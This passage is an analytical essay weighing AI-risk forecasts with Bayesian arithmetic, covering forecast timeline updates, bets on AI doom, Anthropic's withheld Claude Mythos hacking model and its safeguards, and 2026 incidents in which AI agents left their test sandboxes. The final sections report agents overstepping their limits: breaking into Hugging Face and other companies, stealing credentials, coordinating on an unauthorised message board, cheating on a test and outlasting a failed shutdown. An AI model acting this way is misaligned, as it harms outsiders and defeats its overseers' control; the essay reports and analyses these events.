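Their real-world forecasts also moved in both directions. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half, which critics saw as the usual retreat. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for a similar milestone, AI so useful that a company would lay off all its human programmers rather than give it up. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028 because new models were handling longer tasks than the forecasters had expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August.

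The largest change came on 10 November. METR, which tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

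The forecasters moved their dates in both directions and each time gave reasons that others could examine, as people should when responding to evidence. That makes them less suspect than a forecaster who postpones doomsday by a year every year. The size of the last jump is less reassuring. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%, and they have not worked out why it was wrong. The size of the acceleration also depends heavily on METR's estimate, and would be far smaller at the bottom of METR's range. The new dates may be better than the old ones, but it would not be surprising if they moved again.

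### Almost everyone expected too little

A broader comparison suggests that forecasters who expected fast progress did better than most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that if these executives said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

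Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven with a million-dollar Millennium Prize. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 in January and found less than two months later that they were too cautious.

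Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. *AI 2027* has the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

So the people who took a disappointing launch in August 2025 as proof that AI had stalled were badly wrong about progress. They drew a large conclusion from one product. Todd's review did support the sceptics on one point, which was that AI had not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment, as most forecasters, including Todd, had expected.

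Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had examined the election deepfakes, built on that kind of observation in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will matter more than what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

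That identifies the real disagreement with AI 2027, in which the crucial changes happen inside one company that has every reason to adopt its own tools at once. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay those changes. If METR is right about Anthropic, at least one lab is already adopting its own tools fast. But AI research is partly open-ended too, since somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running, and a chasm there could stall the whole process.

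### From fast progress to catastrophe

Suppose a worried person thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2028, and a 25% chance that they lead to a catastrophe if they come. A sceptic agrees about the 40% but thinks the chance of catastrophe would then be only 1%. Each multiplies the two numbers:

worried: 0.40 × 25% = 10%

sceptic: 0.40 × 1% = 0.4%

Suppose AI then improves faster than either expected, and both raise their probability that such AI is coming from 40% to 80%. The worried person's estimate of the risk doubles to 20%, and the sceptic's doubles to 0.8%. Both are right to be more concerned, but they disagree as much as before. Even if they were certain that such AI was coming, their estimates would be only 25% and 1%.

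Everything Todd counted bears on the first number. Test scores and revenues show that the preconditions of a catastrophe may arrive sooner than most people thought, so sceptics can no longer rely on having decades to prepare. They don't show that the systems will have dangerous goals, or that humans will fail to stop them. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study both expected very capable AI by 2100, but disagreed about whether it would lead to catastrophe.

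Speed could also raise the second number by leaving less time for safety research. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to control an AI system that can replace their researchers, and they call for an industry-wide pause. Their argument is about what would happen if such a system were built, so a rising score in mathematics cannot confirm it. Evidence about how AI systems behave when nobody is watching, such as agents leaving their test environments in 2026, is more relevant.

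### A bet on the first day of 2030

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan is right. Caplan paid in advance because he could not pay Yudkowsky after the end of the world.

The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. Doubling $100 over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so somebody who could earn that much by investing the money would break even with no fear of AI. For somebody who could earn 3%, the bet is worth taking if the chance of doom by 2030 is above about 27%, and that threshold rises to 50% if they would earn nothing.

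The bet also defines the end of the world strictly. Its central term, quoted in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is that the world has not ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth" on 1 January 2030. In *AI 2027*, humans lose control of their future around the end of 2027 but are alive and comfortable on that date. Yudkowsky would therefore lose the bet in that story, about six months before everyone died. A win for Caplan would refute the idea that AI would kill everyone in the 2020s, but it would not show that humans were still in control.

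Caplan later made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who took $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet, in which Colbourn accepted €10,000 from a sceptic who put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. The €10,000 bet runs only to the end of 2027, so he too would lose if events followed the scenario exactly.

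### Jacob Coxon's five years

Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived the dispute, gave a similar deadline. In a thread on X quoted in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), he said his colleagues feared extinction by the end of the decade. Soon afterwards he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, which extends the deadline to September 2031.

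Marcus replied within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualified him to report what people there believe, but saw little reason to think those people understand the world beyond their technical work. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to destroy humanity, someone would have to explain how it would kill every last person, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. He added that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

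This is a strong objection to a forecast of extinction, since humans are numerous, scattered and resourceful. It is weaker against forecasts of other catastrophes, such as a machine that kills one person in ten or one that nobody can switch off, because neither would require killing everyone.

Coxon's thread is hard to score because his account of his colleagues' belief would still be true even if the belief were mistaken. His remark on television has a date but no probability. If a viewer took it to mean a 20% chance of extinction within five years, how much each year without a catastrophe should lower that figure would depend on when the viewer thought the danger would come.

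| Uneventful years since September 2026 | Risk spread evenly | Risk rising steadily | All the risk in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If no catastrophe has happened by September 2027, someone who expects the risk to rise steadily should barely change their mind, and it will be too early for critics to claim victory. If none has happened by September 2030, that person's confidence in the original prediction should have fallen by more than half. Anyone whose confidence hasn't changed at all by then must have expected all the risk to fall in the final year of the forecast, and should have said so at the start.

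We will learn more from whether the preconditions arrive than from the first quiet years. Suppose a sceptic gives only a 5% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, compared with the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues give. If it doesn't exist by then, the evidence will favour the sceptic by between 1.5 and 2.7 to 1. If it does, the evidence will favour Lifland and colleagues by between 7 and 13 to 1. Its absence would also make extinction by 2031 less likely, because less time would remain for the steps that have to follow. If the AI does arrive, each quiet year afterwards will be stronger evidence against the warnings than all the quiet years before it arrived, except to somebody who expects the AI to wait before acting.

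## Claude Mythos, the model withheld in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic thought such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

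Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected the hazard to rise and then fall, unlike most people who warn about AI. They thought attackers might gain the advantage in the short term if labs released such models carelessly. In the long run they expected defenders to gain more, because defenders can fix flaws before new code ships. Such a warning should lose credibility fairly quickly if models with these skills become common without safeguards and little harm follows.

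### What Anthropic showed in April

Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

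An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it built 181 working exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a finished one the next morning.

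Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later that it had a particular document in April. A hash can't prove that the flaw described in the document is real, so readers had to rely on contractors hired by Anthropic. They reviewed 198 reports by the model and agreed exactly with the model's rating of the danger in 89% of them.

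Still, this was much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in February 2019, when it published text samples and a list of misuses it could imagine. The people who maintain a program can test whether a flaw lets an attacker in, while finding out whether machine-written propaganda works takes a survey of how readers react. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* drew the same contrast. But the April evidence was about what the model could do, and Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2019, had no measurement of how much damage people would do with it.

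### "Scare, hype, release"

Critics immediately brought up GPT-2. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, said that Anthropic's caution might be justified but repeated an early OpenAI tactic and had "elements of a publicity stunt". It argued that a company ahead of its competitors has little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepares to sell the model.

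When Anthropic released a public version of Mythos in June, Gary Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. He accused them of having used the same tactic for seven years: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after it announced Mythos in April, and that two months later the world had not ended.

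Those two months are no evidence about a public release, because only the selected organisations could use the model. There were about 50 at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced some 150 more on 2 June. "And repeat" is also an exaggeration. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. Amodei and Clark had helped release many models in between, so they do not raise this alarm at every launch.

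Marcus has a stronger case about the incentive, which even people who took the warning seriously recognised. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be warranted this time. Willison had already sided with Anthropic on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting calamity. He called the model "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world.

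As in 2019, some of the alarm came from the press. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had not gone that far, but it was more definite than OpenAI had been about GPT-2. It wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos.

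### Sixteen points on one benchmark

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Newport compared the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, a test in which a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash. Newport called this "solid incremental progress" rather than a nightmarish leap. He added that finding unknown flaws was not new, since Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 of them.

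The gap may be smaller than he thought. The research group Epoch AI, using a later Anthropic document, puts the older model at 74%. But CyberGym is a poor test of what worried Anthropic. Both scores are close to the highest the test allows, which hides differences between strong models, and causing a crash is much easier than carrying out a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a primary reason for the limited release was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and link them into whole attacks.

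Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit-building. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the partners were also spending far more on looking for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

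The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

So Newport was roughly right about finding flaws and wrong about exploiting them. He also relied on weaker evidence, an experiment in which eight cheap models all recognised a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. A reader replied that the experimenters had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to search an entire program. Newport also counted the experiment twice, citing both the company that ran it and an executive who was repeating its results.

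Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the Firefox test was easier than a real attack, because Anthropic had switched off one of the browser's main protections. According to Scientific American, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do at all before April 2025. But the institute's tests had a similar limit, because the simulated networks had almost no defences. Martin compared this to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step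 up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

### The missing false-positive rate

AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She noted that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real) and no comparison with existing security tools. She argued that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while making its claims harder for experts to check. Ajder, another commentator in the article, thought the claims looked substantial and did not regard the announcement as security theatre.

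Khlaaf's request was reasonable, because a scanner that reports thousands of flaws is of little use if most of them aren't real. Anthropic met half of the request in a project update on 22 May. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model rated as serious in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read). They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. Anthropic still gave no comparison with conventional tools.

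Later evidence was less favorable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws about five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicates, which made Garrity doubt the claimed accuracy. That comparison is suggestive at most, because maintainers can often dismiss a bad report faster than they can fix a real flaw, and 2,096 reports were still open. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the count.

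### A public version, for three days

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so it could spot attacks spread over many requests. Approved defenders could use Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted.

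Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic was still saying so on 22 May, 18 days before the release. Critics may fairly suspect that commercial pressure led it to relax its standard. Anthropic says it chose very broad filters so it could release the model quickly, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. This is plausible, since a filter that blocks nearly everything about a subject is easier to build than one that distinguishes defenders from attackers.

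Outsiders had tested the filters before the release. In more than 1,000 hours of testing for a competition that offered rewards, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for any request. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a project partner, showed US officials a report on bypassing the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to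 kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

This episode counts against the theory that the danger was only marketing, because an investor and a government that had not objected to the release both acted as though the danger were real, and their actions hurt Anthropic. It was also embarrassing for Anthropic, because its safeguards had come into doubt within three days. Anthropic later restored both models. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, and in November it again offered a public version with safeguards and a restricted version of its models.

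### What the delay repaired

Some partners made good use of the nine weeks between the April announcement and the June release. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times the usual number of fixes.

Open-source software fared worse, because it often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Schneier, who called the project "a fantastic PR move", wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was strange so few repairs had followed, and he objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. One reason for the low number is that developers by convention get 90 days to fix a flaw before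 its finder publishes it, and for flaws reported in April that period had not ended when Fable 5 came out.

Reporting and repairing the flaws remained slow. Garrity counted 26,153 findings, and fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer after five months. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, but its ledger listed only 202. In 18 cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

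### Why the quiet months are hard to read

By early December, no hacking disaster of the kind Friedman imagined had happened. Critics can say the warning was unfounded, and defenders can say the delay prevented one. The repair figures allow a rough check of the defenders' claim.

The earlier calculation for biological weapons also applies here. A reader who was 50% sure of a danger that had a 50% chance of striking by now should drop to 33% after the quiet months if nobody took precautions. Maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 open-source flaws (14%) by May. If those repairs cut the risk by the same proportion, the reader should end at 36%, only slightly higher. Even this overstates the effect of the repairs, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Repairs should count for much more in Firefox, where the developers fixed everything they reported finding.

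The filters make more difference. If they removed nine-tenths of the risk, the reader's estimate should stay at 49%. The version that worried Anthropic in April had no such filters, and the public has never had it. Fable 5 was released with filters, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the unfiltered model would have been harmless. By contrast, OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 in full.

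GPT-5.5 gives critics a better argument. According to Epoch AI, some of them pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI replies that GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview and was clearly weaker than the version the partners received. The comparison is still evidence against the view that a model near that level would cause havoc at once. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two US presidents, told Scientific American that defenders should take Mythos seriously but that he expected far less harm than the worst case.

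### How much one false alarm should cost the next warning

Marcus's 2019 argument is about trust, and Bayes' rule can show how far it applies. A past false alarm or a financial motive makes it more likely that a company would warn about a harmless model, which lowers the likelihood ratio of the company's next warning.

Suppose a reader is at first 50% sure that a new model is dangerous. If the reader has no reason to distrust the company, they think it is three times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a harmless one. If they remember GPT-2, they lower that to one and a half times. A complete cynic thinks the company would give the warning whether the model was dangerous or harmless. Outsiders then test the model and get a result that is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless, or the reverse.

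| Reader's view of the company | After the warning alone | If the outside test points to danger | If it points to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (ratio of 3) | 75% | 97% | 23% |
| Remembers GPT-2 (1.5) | 60% | 94% | 13% |
| Complete cynic (1) | 50% | 91% | 9% |

Before the test, the trusting reader and the cynic are 25 percentage points apart. If the test points to danger, the gap narrows to 6 points, and they would probably support the same precautions. Newport's rule, that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them, amounts to starting in the bottom row. The rule is sensible, and a reader who followed it in April would have been at little disadvantage once the outside results came in.

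The outsiders were not completely independent of Anthropic, though. The AI Security Institute needed Anthropic's permission to test the model, Mozilla received it through Anthropic's project, and Anthropic supported the development of two of the newer tests in Epoch AI's index. Khlaaf's complaint is also relevant, because a company that withholds a model decides who may check its claims. The company's record should count for more when it lets fewer people check.

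The GPT-2 episode of 2019 matters more for some parts of the warning than for others. It should hardly affect anyone's view of whether Mythos Preview could build exploits, because the British testers and several partners saw it do so. It is a better reason to doubt Anthropic's judgment of how soon severe harm would come, since Clark admitted that OpenAI had misjudged the timing. It also bears on the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had counted but not yet entered in its ledger when Garrity looked, because the public had only the company's word for them.

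## The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, it worried about what people would do with the model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had asked them to attack those targets. Most of the agents were taking hacking tests in sandboxes, which are isolated computer systems meant to keep a model from reaching the outside world.

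### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July, when it said its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In mid-July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

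The agents were cheating on a test that included 198 tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from that set. They were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged findings on a message board they had set up without permission. Many continued the attack days after finding the right answer because they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. The break-in earned them no extra points. Some agents read the board and declined to take part.

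Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

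Meta followed on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to set-up errors that gave the models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the test environment. The contractor Irregular had worked on the tests for both Meta and Anthropic. Meta's model also changed the hacked company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

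Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI's agents had also put 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

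### Two pauses and a European inquiry

OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, starting in late July. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the training and tests need.

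On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced these measures, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company paused training and testing of its most capable models again, this time until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

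The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. It is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and lawyers were already disputing its scope in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

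### Whether the years still count as uneventful

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued that the summer's events had ended the debate over whether the danger was real. Futrelle compared the disclosures to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one in a kitchen can expect more behind the wall. The article quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as writing that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra also doubted that people would get such a clear warning again before it was too late, because future agents could hide their actions better.

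On the day the article appeared, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Gary Marcus's reply to Jacob Coxon gave sceptics a better argument, because stolen credentials do little to explain how a machine would kill everyone. Hugging Face survived the attack, and the agents that attacked it were less formidable than the word "swarm", which some of them used, might suggest. They got in one another's way, and one complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

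AI agents acted against their developers' restrictions and harmed outsiders, so it is no longer true that nothing has happened. This was a small version of what people who worry about loss of control have described. It was not a catastrophe, because nobody is known to have died and OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing. The years since the extinction statement therefore remain uneventful for testing a forecast of extinction, but they do include events relevant to Max Tegmark's forecast that "a lot of lesser disasters" would come first.

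Futrelle's point about cockroaches complicates both descriptions. One of Anthropic's models had broken into a company's systems by April, but Anthropic didn't know until July. An observer who called that spring uneventful would have been wrong and could not have known it. The apparent quiet before July is therefore weaker evidence about break-ins than it seemed at the time, though it is hardly weaker evidence about mass death, which people would notice.

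Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 it examined, which gives some reassurance about what remains out of public view. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, but these included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies.

"Hoax" is the hardest description to defend. It suggests that the people raising the alarm don't believe it, yet OpenAI delayed its own research at what it called great cost. The delay is good evidence that OpenAI feared further break-ins. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI feared extinction, because accidentally hacking another company would also have given it legal and commercial reasons to stop.

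### How much one near miss is worth

A near miss is an incident that shares causes with a feared catastrophe but stops short of it. Several US senators treated the break-ins as near misses in an August letter to Meta (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). They wrote that "we cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before setting federal standards. They feared that a more capable model could compromise financial systems or critical infrastructure.

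Bayes' rule treats a near miss like any other evidence. Suppose a warner had given a 60% chance to a break-in of this kind by the end of 2026, and a sceptic had given 15%. These figures are only illustrations. The break-in favours the warner's forecast by:

0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4

By comparison, three uneventful years count against a risk spread evenly over 30 years by only about 1.1 to 1. If there had been no break-in, the same figures would have favoured the sceptic over the warner by about 2.1 to 1 (0.85 ÷ 0.40).

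The factor of four applies to forecasts of a break-in. It also applies to forecasts of catastrophe only if the two forecasters disagreed about break-ins because they disagreed about catastrophe. Some sceptics might have expected break-ins for ordinary reasons, since companies make mistakes in setting up tests and a model trained to hack will sometimes hack the wrong thing. The table shows how this changes the result for a reader who starts with a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years and thinks a break-in had a 60% chance if that catastrophe is coming.

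| Chance of a break-in if no catastrophe is coming | Ratio in the warner's favour | Reader's estimate after the break-in | After three uneventful years as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 to 1 | 31% | 29% |
| 30% | 2 to 1 | 18% | 17% |
| 50% | 1.2 to 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 60% | 1 to 1 | 10% | 9% |

The near miss outweighs the quiet years many times over in the first row but has no effect in the last, where the quiet years lower the estimate slightly. Most of the argument over the summer's events is about which row to use.

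It would also be a mistake to apply the factor of four again for every victim, because the incidents were far from independent. Five independent incidents would favour the warner by more than 1,000 to 1. But many of OpenAI's incidents involved the same models and the same weaknesses in its systems, and the cases at Anthropic and Meta had similar causes. Once a reader knew about the Hugging Face incident, the later disclosures were much less surprising on either view.

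### What each side had predicted

Neither those who gave the warnings nor their critics made forecasts as easy to check as 60% and 15%, but several said enough to compare with events. In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, since resources help with most goals. According to OpenAI, some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Their behavior matches his argument fairly closely, and their original goal was only to pass a test.

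The lesser disasters Tegmark warned of have begun to happen, though he gave no date for them. Dario Amodei told the Senate to expect biological misuse in two to three years and loss of control after that. The Hugging Face attack happened almost exactly three years after his testimony, so if it counts as loss of control, it came slightly earlier than he expected.

Other warnings were less accurate. *AI 2027* describes a calm that lasts until after humans lose control, but the real AI companies had an embarrassing public failure first. That summer's events are evidence against the prediction that no sign of danger would precede a catastrophe. They may also be good news, because people can now learn from a smaller failure.

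Of the sceptics' arguments, these events weaken David Sacks's the most. In August 2025 he was reassured that models needed prompting and checking, but less than a year later agents spent days on an attack that nobody had asked for. The events partly support Rohit Krishnan's view that engineers make a technology safe as they build it. The models that broke into Hugging Face lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its public products, and OpenAI later found that its ChatGPT set-up could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same test. But the people endangered in July were outsiders who had never agreed to use an unfinished product.

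The Forecasting Research Institute's study provides a check on the factor of four. The institute expected its worried and sceptical groups to agree only slightly more once testers settled whether a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The 2026 break-ins don't clearly show even that ability. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out, and OpenAI describes no agent doing so in its account. The first row of the table therefore seems to give the warners too much credit by the standard both camps set in advance.

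### Near misses in reactors and aircraft

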